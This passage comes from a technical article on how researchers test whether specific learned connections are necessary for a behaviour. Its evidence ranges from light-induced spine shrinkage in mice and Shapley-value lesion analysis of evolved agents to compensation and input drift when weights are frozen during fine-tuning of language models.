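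Like the virus experiment, this one intervened on a large group of synapses. The light reached many fibres of an input pathway, and Nabavi and colleagues didn't count the fibres' synapses. The slow pulses weaken the pathway without returning each synapse to its strength before learning, so they aren't a true reset. Abraham and colleagues add that the critical changes may lie elsewhere in the brain, and that the pathway may have become too weak to retrieve them. The pathway would then be necessary for retrieving the memory but wouldn't store it.

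### Erasing the changes at selected synapses

The most selective animal experiment was in the motor cortex of mice. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny protrusions on the receiving neuron that grow when the synapse strengthens. In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi, Kasai and colleagues used a protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light. Shrinking the spines that had grown while the mice learned a motor skill disrupted that skill. The skill stayed intact when they shrank spines that a different task had strengthened, so the disruption wasn't just the result of shrinking spines in that part of the cortex.

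According to UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*, the labelled spines lay in 10–20% of the neurons, with about 100 in those neurons. If each of those neurons had about 100, a region of 1,000 neurons would contain 10,000 to 20,000 labelled spines. The method labels individual synapses, but the light shrinks all the labelled ones in its path together, so it tests them as a large, well-chosen group.

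According to the University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain*, the experiment indicates that the spine changes are necessary for memory formation. But shrinking the spines after learning shows only that the finished skill depended on them. To test whether the mice could have formed the memory using other spines, an experiment would have to block the growth from the start.

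Abraham and colleagues summarise later work on two memories that shared some amygdala neurons. Weakening or strengthening the synapses that encoded one memory affected only that memory. This is better evidence that the synapses hold specific content than the loss of a single memory would be, though it too concerns groups of synapses rather than individual ones.

An intervention can also erase a memory by strengthening synapses indiscriminately. In the hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, producing LTP after training can make an animal forget a location it has learned. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this disturbs the differences between synapses that learning had strengthened and those it hadn't. For an artificial network, the comparison is to add random changes of the same size as the reset to similar connections and see whether they do as much harm.

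Intervening on one connection is possible in a simpler preparation. Abraham and colleagues describe an experiment in which one *Aplysia* sensory neuron connects to two motor neurons in a dish. Five pulses of serotonin at one connection strengthened it for a long time and left the other unchanged. A single pulse normally has only a brief effect. But when one connection received a single pulse and the other received five, both strengthened for a long time, apparently because the first could use materials the cell had made in response to the five pulses. The experiment measured synaptic strength, not behaviour, but it shows that even with only two connections, what happens at one can determine whether a change at the other lasts.

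### Letting only some pathways learn

Few experiments on animals can restrict plasticity to a chosen set of synapses and block it everywhere else. On a computer this is easy, as in the photograph-classification test in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, which used the CIFAR-10 collection. The network has two streams with four groups of connections:

- W carries activity forward from the image to the answer.
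- W̄ carries the error backward through a separate feedback stream.
- V runs from the forward stream to the feedback stream.
- V̄ runs from the feedback stream to the forward stream, where its signals determine how W changes.

Each group consists of whole weight matrices, one for each step between layers, so the experiment doesn't test individual connections. The researchers initialised all four groups at random, froze some at those values and trained the rest.

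| Groups that could change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| W | about 40%, like a linear model |
| W and V̄ | about 46% |
| W, W̄ and V | similar to W and V̄ |
| All four | about the level of ordinary gradient descent (50.4% in the main comparison) |

The best result required all the pathways to change, so the researchers conclude that none is redundant. At a threshold of 46%, however, neither the plasticity of V̄ nor that of W̄ and V together is necessary, since each can partly replace the other. W could change in every condition, so the experiment doesn't test whether its plasticity is necessary.

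The choice of learning rates could also account for part of the differences. The researchers tried 64 combinations of learning rates for their method and found that V̄ usually needed a rate four times that of W. If the partly frozen networks used the rates chosen for the full network, tuning the rates separately for each might have narrowed the gap.

Freezing V̄ would give very different results from resetting it. Freezing V̄ before learning lowers accuracy because its plasticity helps the network learn. But V̄ only supplies signals for learning, and the network calculates its answers from W alone. With learning switched off after training, the researcher could reset every weight in V̄ without changing any answers. The learned changes in V̄ therefore don't store what the network has learned about photographs.

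The fixed connections matter too. Feedback alignment, an older method, also changes only W. Its feedback weights are random and fixed, but each feedback unit connects to one matching forward unit rather than randomly to all of them. In the paper's main comparison, it reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 40% for W alone in the restricted network. The comparison isn't exact, because feedback alignment also treats inactive units differently in the feedback stream, but it suggests that the same group can be sufficient for a given accuracy with one set of fixed connections and insufficient with another.

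*Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) presents a related theory with a similar conclusion, that learning can resemble gradient descent without plasticity in both of a neuron's two sets of weights. One set carries a signal for computing the answer, and the other carries a signal for learning. If either set settles to a stable value for a given input, the learning signal becomes related to the gradient, even if the other set never changes. This doesn't contradict the results on photographs, because a network can follow a usable version of the gradient and still learn less well than a fully plastic one.

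Kim, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) give a more detailed example of how the rest of a network can make a limited set of changes sufficient in *Distributing task-related neural activity across a cortical network through task-independent connections*. They simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons with strong random connections. They then added plastic synapses onto a subset of the excitatory neurons, which made up 36% of all neurons. Neurons in this subset received only about 30 plastic synapses for every 1,000 fixed ones.

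The researchers trained these synapses until the chosen neurons reproduced recordings from the motor cortex of mice that were preparing to lick left or right. The other 64% of neurons received no plastic synapses, but their activity also came to reflect the upcoming choice. The activity of the untrained inhibitory neurons resembled that of a type of real neuron whose recordings were not used in training. The learned activity spread through the original strong connections, and it did not spread in networks without strong coupling.

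The plastic synapses were sufficient to produce the widespread activity, but only in combination with strong connections that training never altered. A researcher who looked only at activity after training might have concluded that learning had changed synapses throughout the network. The result applies to the plastic synapses as a whole set, and only to patterns of activity, because the simulation did not include licking. Miconi and colleagues' network also benefited from its fixed connections. It learned new handwritten characters with only 320 plastic connections, but the outer process had already optimised the fixed ones to supply those 320 with useful signals.

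### A change that every task needs

Some connections are necessary because every task uses the signal they carry. Suppose that two inputs, x1 and x2, reach a hidden unit through weights a and b, and that a relay connection with weight r carries the unit's activity to the output:

output = r × (a x1 + b x2)

The output should equal x1 in task A and x2 in task B. The network starts with r = 0.2 and a = b = 0.5. After learning task A, it has r = 1, a = 1 and b = 0. An identical copy of the starting network that learns task B instead ends with r = 1, a = 0 and b = 1.

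With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the network trained on task A should give an output of 1. Resetting the relay r reduces this to 0.2, while resetting a reduces it only to 0.5. By this test, the relay is the more important connection, and its change is necessary for both tasks. But r has the same value after either task, so its change does not indicate which task the network has learned.

A swap test can show the difference. The researcher replaces a connection with the corresponding one from the copy trained on the other task, instead of returning it to its initial strength.

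| Intervention on the network trained on task A | Output (should be 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Reset r to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reset a to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replace r with its value from the task B copy | 1 |
| Replace a with its value from the task B copy | 0 |

Swapping r has no effect, while swapping a removes the correct response entirely. The relay's change explains why the network can respond strongly, but not why it responds to x1 instead of x2. A write-in test would be less helpful. Raising r to 1 in the untrained network gives an output of 0.5, and raising a to 1 gives 0.2, so neither change is sufficient and the relay again appears more important.

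Fine-tuned language models probably contain similar changes, such as those that set the expected form of an answer. In a gated plastic network, the connection that brings in the reward could have the same role during learning. Blocking its signal from the start might prevent the network from learning any task, but blocking it after learning, with plasticity off, might not affect what the network has learned.

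Miconi's evolved network, which has 16 possible tasks, would suit a swap test. Because lifetimes on the same task also differ, swapping a connection between tasks has to have a larger effect than swapping it between two lifetimes on the same task. With one saved network per task and 1,000 steps per test, swapping each of the 4,900 connections between every ordered pair of tasks would take about 1.2 billion steps, roughly half as many as the full reset sweep. Swapping only the connections that a reset has identified as critical would leave enough computation to repeat the swaps over many lifetimes.

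## Connections that duplicate or depend on one another

Resetting a connection measures its effect while every other learned change is still in place. If either of two learned changes is enough to produce a behaviour, resetting one has no effect, but resetting both removes the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both changes, resetting either one removes it, so each appears to account for the whole behaviour and their measured effects add up to 200%.

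A connection can depend on others that duplicate each other. Suppose three connections, a, b and c, have changed during learning, and a behaviour appears only if c's change is present along with a's or b's. The score is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 when it doesn't. Resetting only a or only b leaves the score at 1, while resetting c lowers it to 0, so testing one connection at a time would identify only c as critical. But applying c's change alone to an untrained copy doesn't produce the behaviour, and resetting a and b together removes it, just as resetting c does.

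### Averaging over every order

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among members who contribute unequally. To apply it to learned changes, a researcher starts with an untrained copy of the network and writes in the changes one at a time until the copy matches the trained network. A connection's marginal contribution is the rise in performance when its change goes in. Its Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

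value of i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is the set of connections that come before i in the order. The value v(S) is the network's performance when only the changes to the connections in S are present, minus the untrained network's performance. Plasticity stays off during every test. Three connections can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of writing in | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Contribution of c |
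|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The single resets gave 0, 0 and 1 for a, b and c, whereas the Shapley values are positive for a and b and still highest for c. Shapley values always add up to the network's total improvement, because the contributions within each order do. Two connections with interchangeable roles get the same value, and a connection that never makes a difference gets zero.

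With only two connections, each one's Shapley value is the average of the effect of writing its change in and the effect of resetting it. In the earlier example of two multiplied weights, writing in either change supplied 9% of the gain and resetting either removed 91%, so each has a Shapley value of 50%.

The same calculation works for freezing before learning if v(S) is the performance after a lifetime in which only the connections in S could change. In the two-connection example where the output is a sum, either connection can learn the task alone, so each gets a value of 1/2, even though freezing only one does no lasting harm.

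### Measuring interaction

A Shapley value doesn't show whether two connections duplicate or depend on each other. For this, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, use an interaction term:

interaction of i and j = value of the pair − value of i without j − value of j without i

The pair's value is its Shapley value when both changes are always made together, as if they were one connection. The other two terms are each connection's value when the other stays reset. The interaction is negative when the connections overlap and positive when they achieve more together than separately.

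| How the behaviour depends on a and b | Loss from resetting a | Gain from writing in only a | Shapley value of a | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| It requires both | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the three-connection example, a and b can replace each other, and their interaction is −1/2. The interaction between c and either of them is +1/2.

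### Lesions in evolved agents

Eytan Ruppin's group at Tel Aviv University developed these methods largely on evolved agents, simulated creatures whose small recurrent networks come from an evolutionary search. The first version, which Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin described in *Who Does What?*, silenced sets of neurons and gave each neuron a contribution based on the resulting performance, without using Shapley values. It predicted performance by adding up the contributions of the intact neurons and applying a non-decreasing function to the sum. The algorithm alternately adjusted the contributions and the function until the predictions fitted the results.

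They first tried the method on a network of ten neurons that they had built to include redundancy and feedback. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, the method predicted performance on 230 test combinations with a correlation of 0.998. Silencing one neuron at a time failed to detect the importance of three neurons with redundant roles. Scoring neurons by how closely their activity followed performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no real influence.

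Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then analysed three evolved networks that controlled foraging and navigating agents. Each contained a "command neuron" that switched the agent between modes of behaviour, and the method gave it a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons had contributions near zero in an agent that could sense its position, but large contributions in two agents whose memory relied on feedback from those neurons. These results agreed with the researchers' earlier analyses of the networks.

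Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) presented a fuller treatment, functional contribution analysis, in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*. In evolved agents, it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did. They also applied it to the connections to find the main functional backbone of the wiring. This is unusually close to a search for critical connections, but they analyzed the wiring of finished networks, not changes the agents had learned during their lives.

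A single sum of the connections' contributions can't represent every kind of interaction. For example, a behaviour might appear only when connections a and b are both intact, or when c and d are. Because it appears with a and b but not with a and c, b must contribute more than c. But it also appears with c and d and not with b and d, which would require c to contribute more than b, so no set of contributions fits.

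Shapley values avoid this problem because they don't assume any formula for how the parts combine. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced them to lesion studies as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. They applied it to a model of the circuit that makes lampreys swim and to experiments that temporarily disabled parts of cats' brains by cooling them. The early versions required the network's performance, measured or estimated, under every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presents variants for larger systems and applies them to foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements.

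The results can depend heavily on estimates. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments that used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Eight pairs allow 256 combinations, but the experiments covered only 31, so a statistical model had to predict the rest. When tested on results left out of the fit, the model explained 65–80% of the variance, depending on which chemical the worms were seeking. One pair of neurons contributed most for all four chemicals, as the original study had found. Another had a negative contribution, which fits later evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxic substances. However, the model would have had little basis for predicting redundancy between two pairs if it appeared only in an untested combination.

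### A cut that repairs another cut

Fakhar and Hilgetag also applied the Shapley method to the *Space Invaders* network whose 51 connections they had cut one at a time. They drew 1,000 random orders for the connections and another 1,000 for the 19 units, which gave about 70,000 combinations of lesions, and let the network play 16 games under each combination.

The unit for "no action" had the highest Shapley value of all the units, although it had looked unimportant when units were silenced one at a time. Most of that value came from the unit's connection to itself, the connection whose removal had done the most damage. A connection from one of the inputs to the same unit had a large negative Shapley value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

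The network needs the self-connection only because the input connection drives the "no action" unit, so cutting both connections restores normal play. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second injury repairs the deficit from the first. Evolution had kept the troublesome input connection and added the self-connection, which cancelled its effect.

The two values can be derived in an idealised version, where the network scores 0 if the input connection is present without the self-connection and 1 otherwise. Adding the self-connection raises the score by 1 only if the input connection is already there, so its Shapley value is +1/2. Adding the input connection lowers the score by 1 unless the self-connection is already there, so its value is −1/2.

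Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a negative value as how much an element lowers performance on average. But that average includes many damaged networks. In the intact network, removing the input connection would not improve performance, because the self-connection already cancels its effect. Shapley values are therefore a poor guide for choosing which learned changes to undo to improve a working network.

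In the same study, single cuts that did more harm also tended to disturb the correlations between units' activity more, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship. The agreement between harm and disturbance does not necessarily confirm the ranking, because both were measured from the same single cuts and could miss the same interactions.

### Twelve million pairs

The 4,900 connections in Miconi's evolved network form about 12 million pairs (4,900 × 4,899 / 2). Resetting every pair in 500 saved networks, with a 1,000-step test each time, would take about 6 trillion steps, about 2,450 times as many as resetting every connection alone. At a trillion multiplications per second, this would take about eight hours. Freezing every pair before learning would take 120 trillion steps, or about two weeks at the same speed, including the updates to the plastic weights.

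Testing all 12 million pairs is therefore possible in a network this small, though an effect would have to reach about 5.9 standard errors to pass a Bonferroni correction. Testing pairs would also miss redundancy among three connections, where resetting two still leaves a substitute. Covering every set of three would take about 20 billion tests. In a network with a million connections, covering just the pairs would take about 500 billion.

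**Sampling** replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random selection. Each order gives one measurement for every connection, so 1,000 orders of 4,900 connections require 4.9 million tests. If each order uses one saved network, these tests take 4.9 billion steps, only twice as many as the sweep of single resets. In the three-connection example, 1,000 orders would estimate a's value of 1/6 with a standard error of about 0.012. With 100 orders, the number Fakhar and Hilgetag used for pairs, the standard error would be about 0.037.

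Sampling works badly when a behaviour requires many changes at once. If it requires all 4,900, only the last change in each order makes a difference, so sampling 1,000 orders leaves at least 3,900 connections with an estimate of exactly zero. Yet resetting any one of those connections in the trained network would remove the behaviour. Single resets and sampled Shapley values can each find connections that the other misses, which is a reason to run both.

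**Grouping** treats several connections as one. Grouping the connections that feed into each unit would reduce Miconi's network to 70 groups and 2,415 pairs of groups. However, helpful and harmful connections in the same group can cancel out, as they did when Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced the whole "no action" unit. Grouping also changes the values of everything outside the group. In the three-connection example, a and b had 1/3 between them and c had 2/3 when all three were treated separately. If a and b form one group, the group and c are each necessary, so each gets 1/2.

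Researchers studying large networks have little choice but to score connections in groups. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values practically destroyed the network's accuracy. This shows that the filters were important as a set, but not what each one contributed. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) analysed a language model's 256 "experts", large blocks of weights that each process only some of the text. Even with so few elements, the calculation took nearly nine days on one graphics processor.

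Researchers can also remove larger and larger groups to see how much a network can lose. Xie and Ocker (2025), in *The Impact of Structural Changes on Learning Capacity in the Fly Olfactory*, simulated the part of a fly larva's brain that learns smells, with 110 cells feeding into 18 real outputs and one artificial one. When they removed cells at random, the final error of most outputs began to rise only after they had removed 70. The exceptions were two outputs with only 6 and 17 input cells, against an average of about 46. When they removed the cells with the strongest connections first, the error began to rise at 20. Because the outputs learned the task after the removal, the experiment can't show how much of this tolerance came from existing redundancy and how much may have come from the surviving connections learning to compensate.

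Searching by halves needs the fewest tests. The researcher resets half of the learned changes, splits whichever half removes the behaviour when reset, and repeats. If the behaviour depends on a single change out of 4,900, this finds it in about 13 rounds. The search can fail when two changes, a and b, are redundant. Once a split separates them, whether that is the first split or a later one, resetting either half has no effect because the other half still contains a substitute. This result is useful because it suggests redundancy.

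A slower search avoids the dead end by resetting the changes one after another. The researcher leaves each change reset if the behaviour survives and restores it if the behaviour disappears. In the three-connection example, starting with a leaves b and c, and starting with b leaves a and c. Every change in the remaining set is necessary, provided that resetting more changes never brings the behaviour back. The search takes 4,900 tests and finds one such set, but does not show how many others exist.

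### The microprocessor objection

Lesion studies face a more basic objection, which better accounting of interactions doesn't remove. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording had the processor's complete wiring diagram and could disable any of its 3,510 transistors. They also knew what a good explanation looks like. The processor reads an instruction, moves numbers between small stores called registers, and adds them in a unit built from simple logic gates. Their list of the transistors each game needed didn't lead to that explanation. They argue that locating a function, at any scale, is only the earliest step towards understanding it.

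*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar argument with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all the computers with no picture have a damaged video card. She concludes correctly that the card is necessary for the display, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

Fakhar and Hilgetag respond that Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, and that lesioning combinations of elements shows more reliably what each one contributes. Their results support this for redundancy and for paradoxical effects. But the main complaint was that a transistor's function isn't specific to one game, and measuring its contribution more accurately doesn't change that.

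In the relay example from the previous section, learning task A raised the relay's weight r from 0.2 to 1 and the input weight a from 0.5 to 1, so the output for the test input, r × a, rose from 0.1 to 1. The Shapley value of r is 0.6 and that of a is 0.3. These are the correct shares of the gain, but the problem is that r gets the larger one even though its change is the same in both tasks.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions could have been more informative if they had been able to isolate a single function, perhaps by making the processor repeat the same mathematical operation at every step. They add that this is extremely difficult in neuroscience, because even simple behaviours involve many functions. It is easier in an artificial network, where a researcher can choose two tasks that differ in only one respect and compare which learned changes each requires.

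Another answer is to make narrower claims. Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions to test a specific hypothesis rather than to map functions. They cite work that combined disturbances of the motor cortex with a computational model to study how mice hold a decision in short-term memory. The cortical activity usually withstood a disturbance, but occasionally it switched to a different state and the mouse made the wrong choice. The hypothesis was about how this activity held the decision, so disturbing the activity could help test it. Similarly, the microprocessor objection does little to weaken the claim that a behaviour fails without a particular learned change, but it does apply to the further claim that the connection exists for that behaviour.

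### From contribution to mechanism

Shapley values can narrow down where to look, but they don't show what computation takes place there. Even with interaction terms, different mechanisms can look alike. In the idealised *Space Invaders* example, the interaction between the self-connection and the input connection is +1, the same as for two connections that a behaviour requires together. But here one connection only cancels the other, and the network plays well with both removed.

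Dixit and colleagues calculate a separate value for each part of the output, such as each pixel of a generated image. This can show that a unit affects one region of the image and not another, but it doesn't show how the unit's inputs and weights produce that effect.

Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley analysis to identify which two of their network's 51 connections to examine, but they had to record its units during games to explain the paradoxical effect. With the self-connection cut, the activity of a frequently used action decayed and the "no action" unit took over.

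## How learning elsewhere hides the effect of a frozen connection

Redundancy is present in a network before testing, whereas compensation can develop when a connection is frozen and the rest of the network keeps learning. Other connections learn what the frozen one would have learned, creating a substitute that the untouched network never had. Learning elsewhere can also cause input drift, a change in the activity reaching the frozen connection that alters the connection's role but not its weight. Neither compensation nor input drift arises when a researcher resets a connection and tests the network with plasticity off.

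### Learning that moves to other connections

In the two-connection example, each update is proportional to the remaining error. Freezing connection 1 makes the error shrink more slowly, so connection 2 receives larger updates than it would without the freeze. With a learning rate of 0.25, connection 2's first update is the same size in both cases. After four steps, its next update is five times as large with connection 1 frozen as without the freeze. After ten steps, it is 58 times as large, though the updates are small in both cases by then.

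In an untouched network, then, learning in one connection holds back learning in the other. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect between whole layers. It studied language models that combine attention layers, which can look back at every earlier word, with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The small test models had two layers of each kind and had to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. To measure a layer's contribution, the researchers replaced its output with its output for a different digit and recorded how much the model's preference for the correct digit fell.

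In normal training, the recurrent layers came to do most of the copying. When Shen and colleagues froze these layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution immediately rose sharply. The gradients in the attention layers grew gradually, as in the two-connection example, to about ten times their normal size. If such a model ends up copying digits as well as before, a researcher who looks only at accuracy might conclude that learning in the recurrent layers was irrelevant, even though a model trained without freezing depends on it.

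A temporary freeze can even improve the final network. Shen and colleagues trained language models of six sizes, up to a billion parameters, with the recurrent layers frozen for roughly the first tenth of training. All six did better than normally trained models on tests of finding information in a text. On one set of these tests, the largest model averaged 38.1%, compared with 36.5% when trained normally.

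### Where compensation fails

Other connections can compensate only if they can produce the missing change and the learning rule pushes them towards it. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with a language model of 160 million parameters that had to memorise a sequence word for word. When the sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention heads, in which only the feed-forward layers learned, memorised 40 tokens (words or word fragments) on average, about 80% of what a fully trainable model memorised. When the sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model with frozen attention couldn't memorise it. The same freeze can therefore look fairly harmless or decisive, depending on how often the sequence appears in training.

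Attention compensated less well for frozen feed-forward layers. Attention alone could not memorise the rarer sequence either, and the paper concludes that the feed-forward layers are strictly necessary. These layers hold 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads only 17%, so part of the difference may come from attention having fewer weights free to learn. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also found that a model learned few new facts with its feed-forward layers frozen. When only the attention's query, key or value weights could change, the score on new facts was about 0.006.

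The learning rule can prevent other connections from compensating even when they have the capacity to do so. In the idealised ranking network of Levine and colleagues, connections change only after a wrong answer, and each change is proportional to the output. In the earlier example with four connections, the output starts at −2 and has to become positive. Each wrong answer multiplies the output by 1 − nη, where n is the number of plastic connections and η is the learning rate.

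| Learning rate | Output after one trial, all four plastic | Output after one trial, one frozen | What happens next in the frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 | +1 | The answer is correct, so learning stops |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 | The output shrinks to −0.02, then −0.002, and never becomes positive |

At the higher rate, the frozen network gets the answer right but never regains its full margin, because the gate closes after a correct answer. At the lower rate, it never learns the pair, however many trials it has. Freezing any of the four connections has this result, so each would count as critical in a freezing test, although they are interchangeable. The original items had 100 elements each, which gives 200 connections, and freezing one of those would seldom change whether the network succeeds.

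### A fixed weight in a changed role

Suppose an input of 1 reaches a hidden unit through a weight of 0.5, and a frozen connection with a weight of 0.8 carries the unit's activity to the output. The output is 0.4. If the target is 1, training can raise the first weight to 1.25, which brings the output to 1. The network has compensated by changing what the frozen connection receives. The frozen weight has not changed, so resetting it would have no effect, but cutting the connection would remove the entire output. If an older task needed an output of 0.4 for the same input, the network can no longer perform it.

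Frozen weights can become useful even if they were never trained. In an attention layer, the query and key weights determine which earlier words the layer draws on. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) froze these weights at random values and trained the rest of the network. The network still formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. It solved retrieval tasks about as well as a fully trained network, though its performance fell faster than the trained network's as retrieval became more complex. The other weights had learned to use the random ones, at least for the easier tasks.

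Input drift is a practical problem for developers who freeze weights to preserve what a network has learned. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, trained a small image network, VGG-8, on 20 classes of photographs and then on house-number digits. In one condition, they froze all the connection weights in the body of the network and trained only a new final layer and the numbers that rescale and shift each unit's activity. Accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.44%, compared with 7.52% after training the whole network and 5% expected from guessing. Freezing the connections did not preserve the old ability, because changes in scale and shift altered the activity passing through them.

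### Cutting the paths into a frozen core

Mobahi and Bartlett's remedy, Dispersed Elastic Fine-Tuning (DEFT), freezes the units whose removal would do the most damage and cuts every connection from a trainable unit into a frozen one. It keeps the connections from frozen units to trainable ones, so the trainable units can still use the frozen units' outputs when learning the new task. In their experiment, the network kept 52.14% accuracy on the old task (photographs) and reached 89.79% on the new one (digits). Training only the final layer kept 63.13% on the photographs but reached only 36.11% on the digits.

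Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, separated the effect of choosing the right units from the effect of cutting the connections. The paper's selection rule starts from a unit's capacity c, the size of its outgoing weights multiplied by its typical activity (the root mean square). In a layer of N units whose capacities add up to E, the score is

removal-value = N c / (E − c)

This approximates the harm from removing the unit, averaged over all possible orders of removing the layer's units, whereas DEFT uses the harm along a single order. Aguilar froze 40% or 70% of the units in VGG-8, chosen by removal-value, by DEFT's rule or at random, and trained the network with the paths into the frozen core either cut or open. The figures are percentage accuracy on the old photographs, averaged over 20 transfers.

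| Selection rule | 40% frozen, paths open | 40% frozen, paths cut | 70% frozen, paths open | 70% frozen, paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.36 | 5.03 | 6.99 | 8.69 |
| DEFT | 6.21 | 13.88 | 5.08 | 52.11 |
| Removal-value | 6.67 | 18.54 | 5.58 | 57.33 |

All these networks reached about 81% on the digits, so the differences in the table don't come from failure to learn the new task. With 70% of the units frozen and the paths cut, removal-value preserved 5.22 percentage points more than DEFT, with a standard error of 0.51. With the paths open, removal-value had no advantage over random selection and did slightly worse when 70% of the units were frozen. Choosing the right units and cutting the paths that let their inputs change therefore each helped little without the other.

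Freezing also has to be compared with simpler precautions. Training the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate preserved 32.56% of old-task accuracy, with similar accuracy on the digits. This was better than every network with 40% of its units frozen. Only the two well-chosen cores with 70% of units frozen and their paths cut preserved more.

### Why a transformer leaves the paths open

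Language models mostly use the transformer design, in which each block contains attention and a feed-forward layer. The blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each word. Each attention or feed-forward layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. For a feed-forward unit in block ℓ, the stream contains

word's initial values + outputs of all earlier blocks + attention output of block ℓ

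A frozen unit that reads from the residual stream receives the sum of earlier layers' contributions, which is rescaled and then multiplied by the unit's input weights. If any of those layers changes, the unit's input can change too. In VGG-8, a researcher can cut the connection from one trainable unit to one frozen unit. This isn't possible in the residual stream, because the frozen unit receives only the sum and has no separate connection to each source. Cutting its connection to one element of the stream would also remove what the frozen layers had added to that element.

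Aguilar measured what had changed the inputs to a frozen core of feed-forward units after fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Attention accounted for about 49% of the change and the trainable feed-forward units for about 27%. Another 24% came from frozen units in earlier blocks, because a frozen unit still passes on changes made elsewhere when its own inputs change.

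Since the paths stay open, Aguilar's policy for transformers is to freeze the weights whose updates would disturb the network most. If unit i receives activity x_j through a weight, changing that weight by δ changes the unit's total by δx_j, whatever the weight's current size. The drift-value of the weight is

drift-value = r_i² × average of x_j²

where r_i measures how strongly the unit's total affects the output of its feed-forward layer. The score assumes that all the weights receive updates of similar size with independent signs. It differs in an instructive way from Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies a weight's size by the typical activity it receives. Size matters when a researcher cuts a weight, because cutting removes all of it, but freezing only prevents a change.

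Guarded Freezing, as Aguilar calls it, uses removal-value when the paths into the core are cut and drift-value when they are open. To test drift-value, Aguilar trained Qwen3-1.7B on 150 invented facts for 40 passes through the data, at a learning rate high enough to damage its old abilities. Retention is the model's lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. In every row from "Attention only" down, all the attention weights were frozen, and in the rows below that one, about 35% of the feed-forward weights were frozen too.

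| What stayed frozen | Retention | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention only | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Plus random weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Plus weights with the highest Wanda scores | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Plus weights with the highest drift-values | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Plus weights with the highest Fisher scores | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.577. Drift-value did clearly better than Wanda and random selection, but the difference between it and the Fisher score was too small to tell which is better. Drift-value needs only forward passes, while the Fisher score also needs gradients. Across nine runs per model, neither was clearly better on any of the six models Aguilar tested at this length of training. After 160 passes, drift-value led by 0.043 on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but recalculating the Fisher scores every 20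 passes removed most of that lead.

The recalculation is also evidence that frozen weights change roles. After 40 passes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 64% of the originally selected weights were still in the top group of the new Fisher ranking. The other 36% had dropped out because the network around them had changed, even though their own values were fixed.

These scores identify weights to protect in order to preserve old abilities, but they don't show where the model stored the new facts. As the last column of the table shows, the model learned about 99% of the facts whichever weights Aguilar froze. The remaining feed-forward weights were enough in every condition, so none of the frozen sets was necessary for learning the facts. Wanda, drift-value and the Fisher score each rank single weights, but Aguilar froze the selected weights together, so the results don't show the effect of freezing any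 one of them.

Aguilar trained DINOv3, a vision transformer, to recognise three-dimensional objects from sets of points. Freezing the entire original network and adding 10% more units to each feed-forward layer gave an accuracy of 0.868 on the new task, against 0.871 when the whole original network could change. With the new units and a trainable layer that converted the points into inputs, the network could learn the task without changing its original connections. Its accuracy on photographs, originally 0.728, was 0.725 after training with the original network frozen and 0.025 after full training.

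### Detecting compensation

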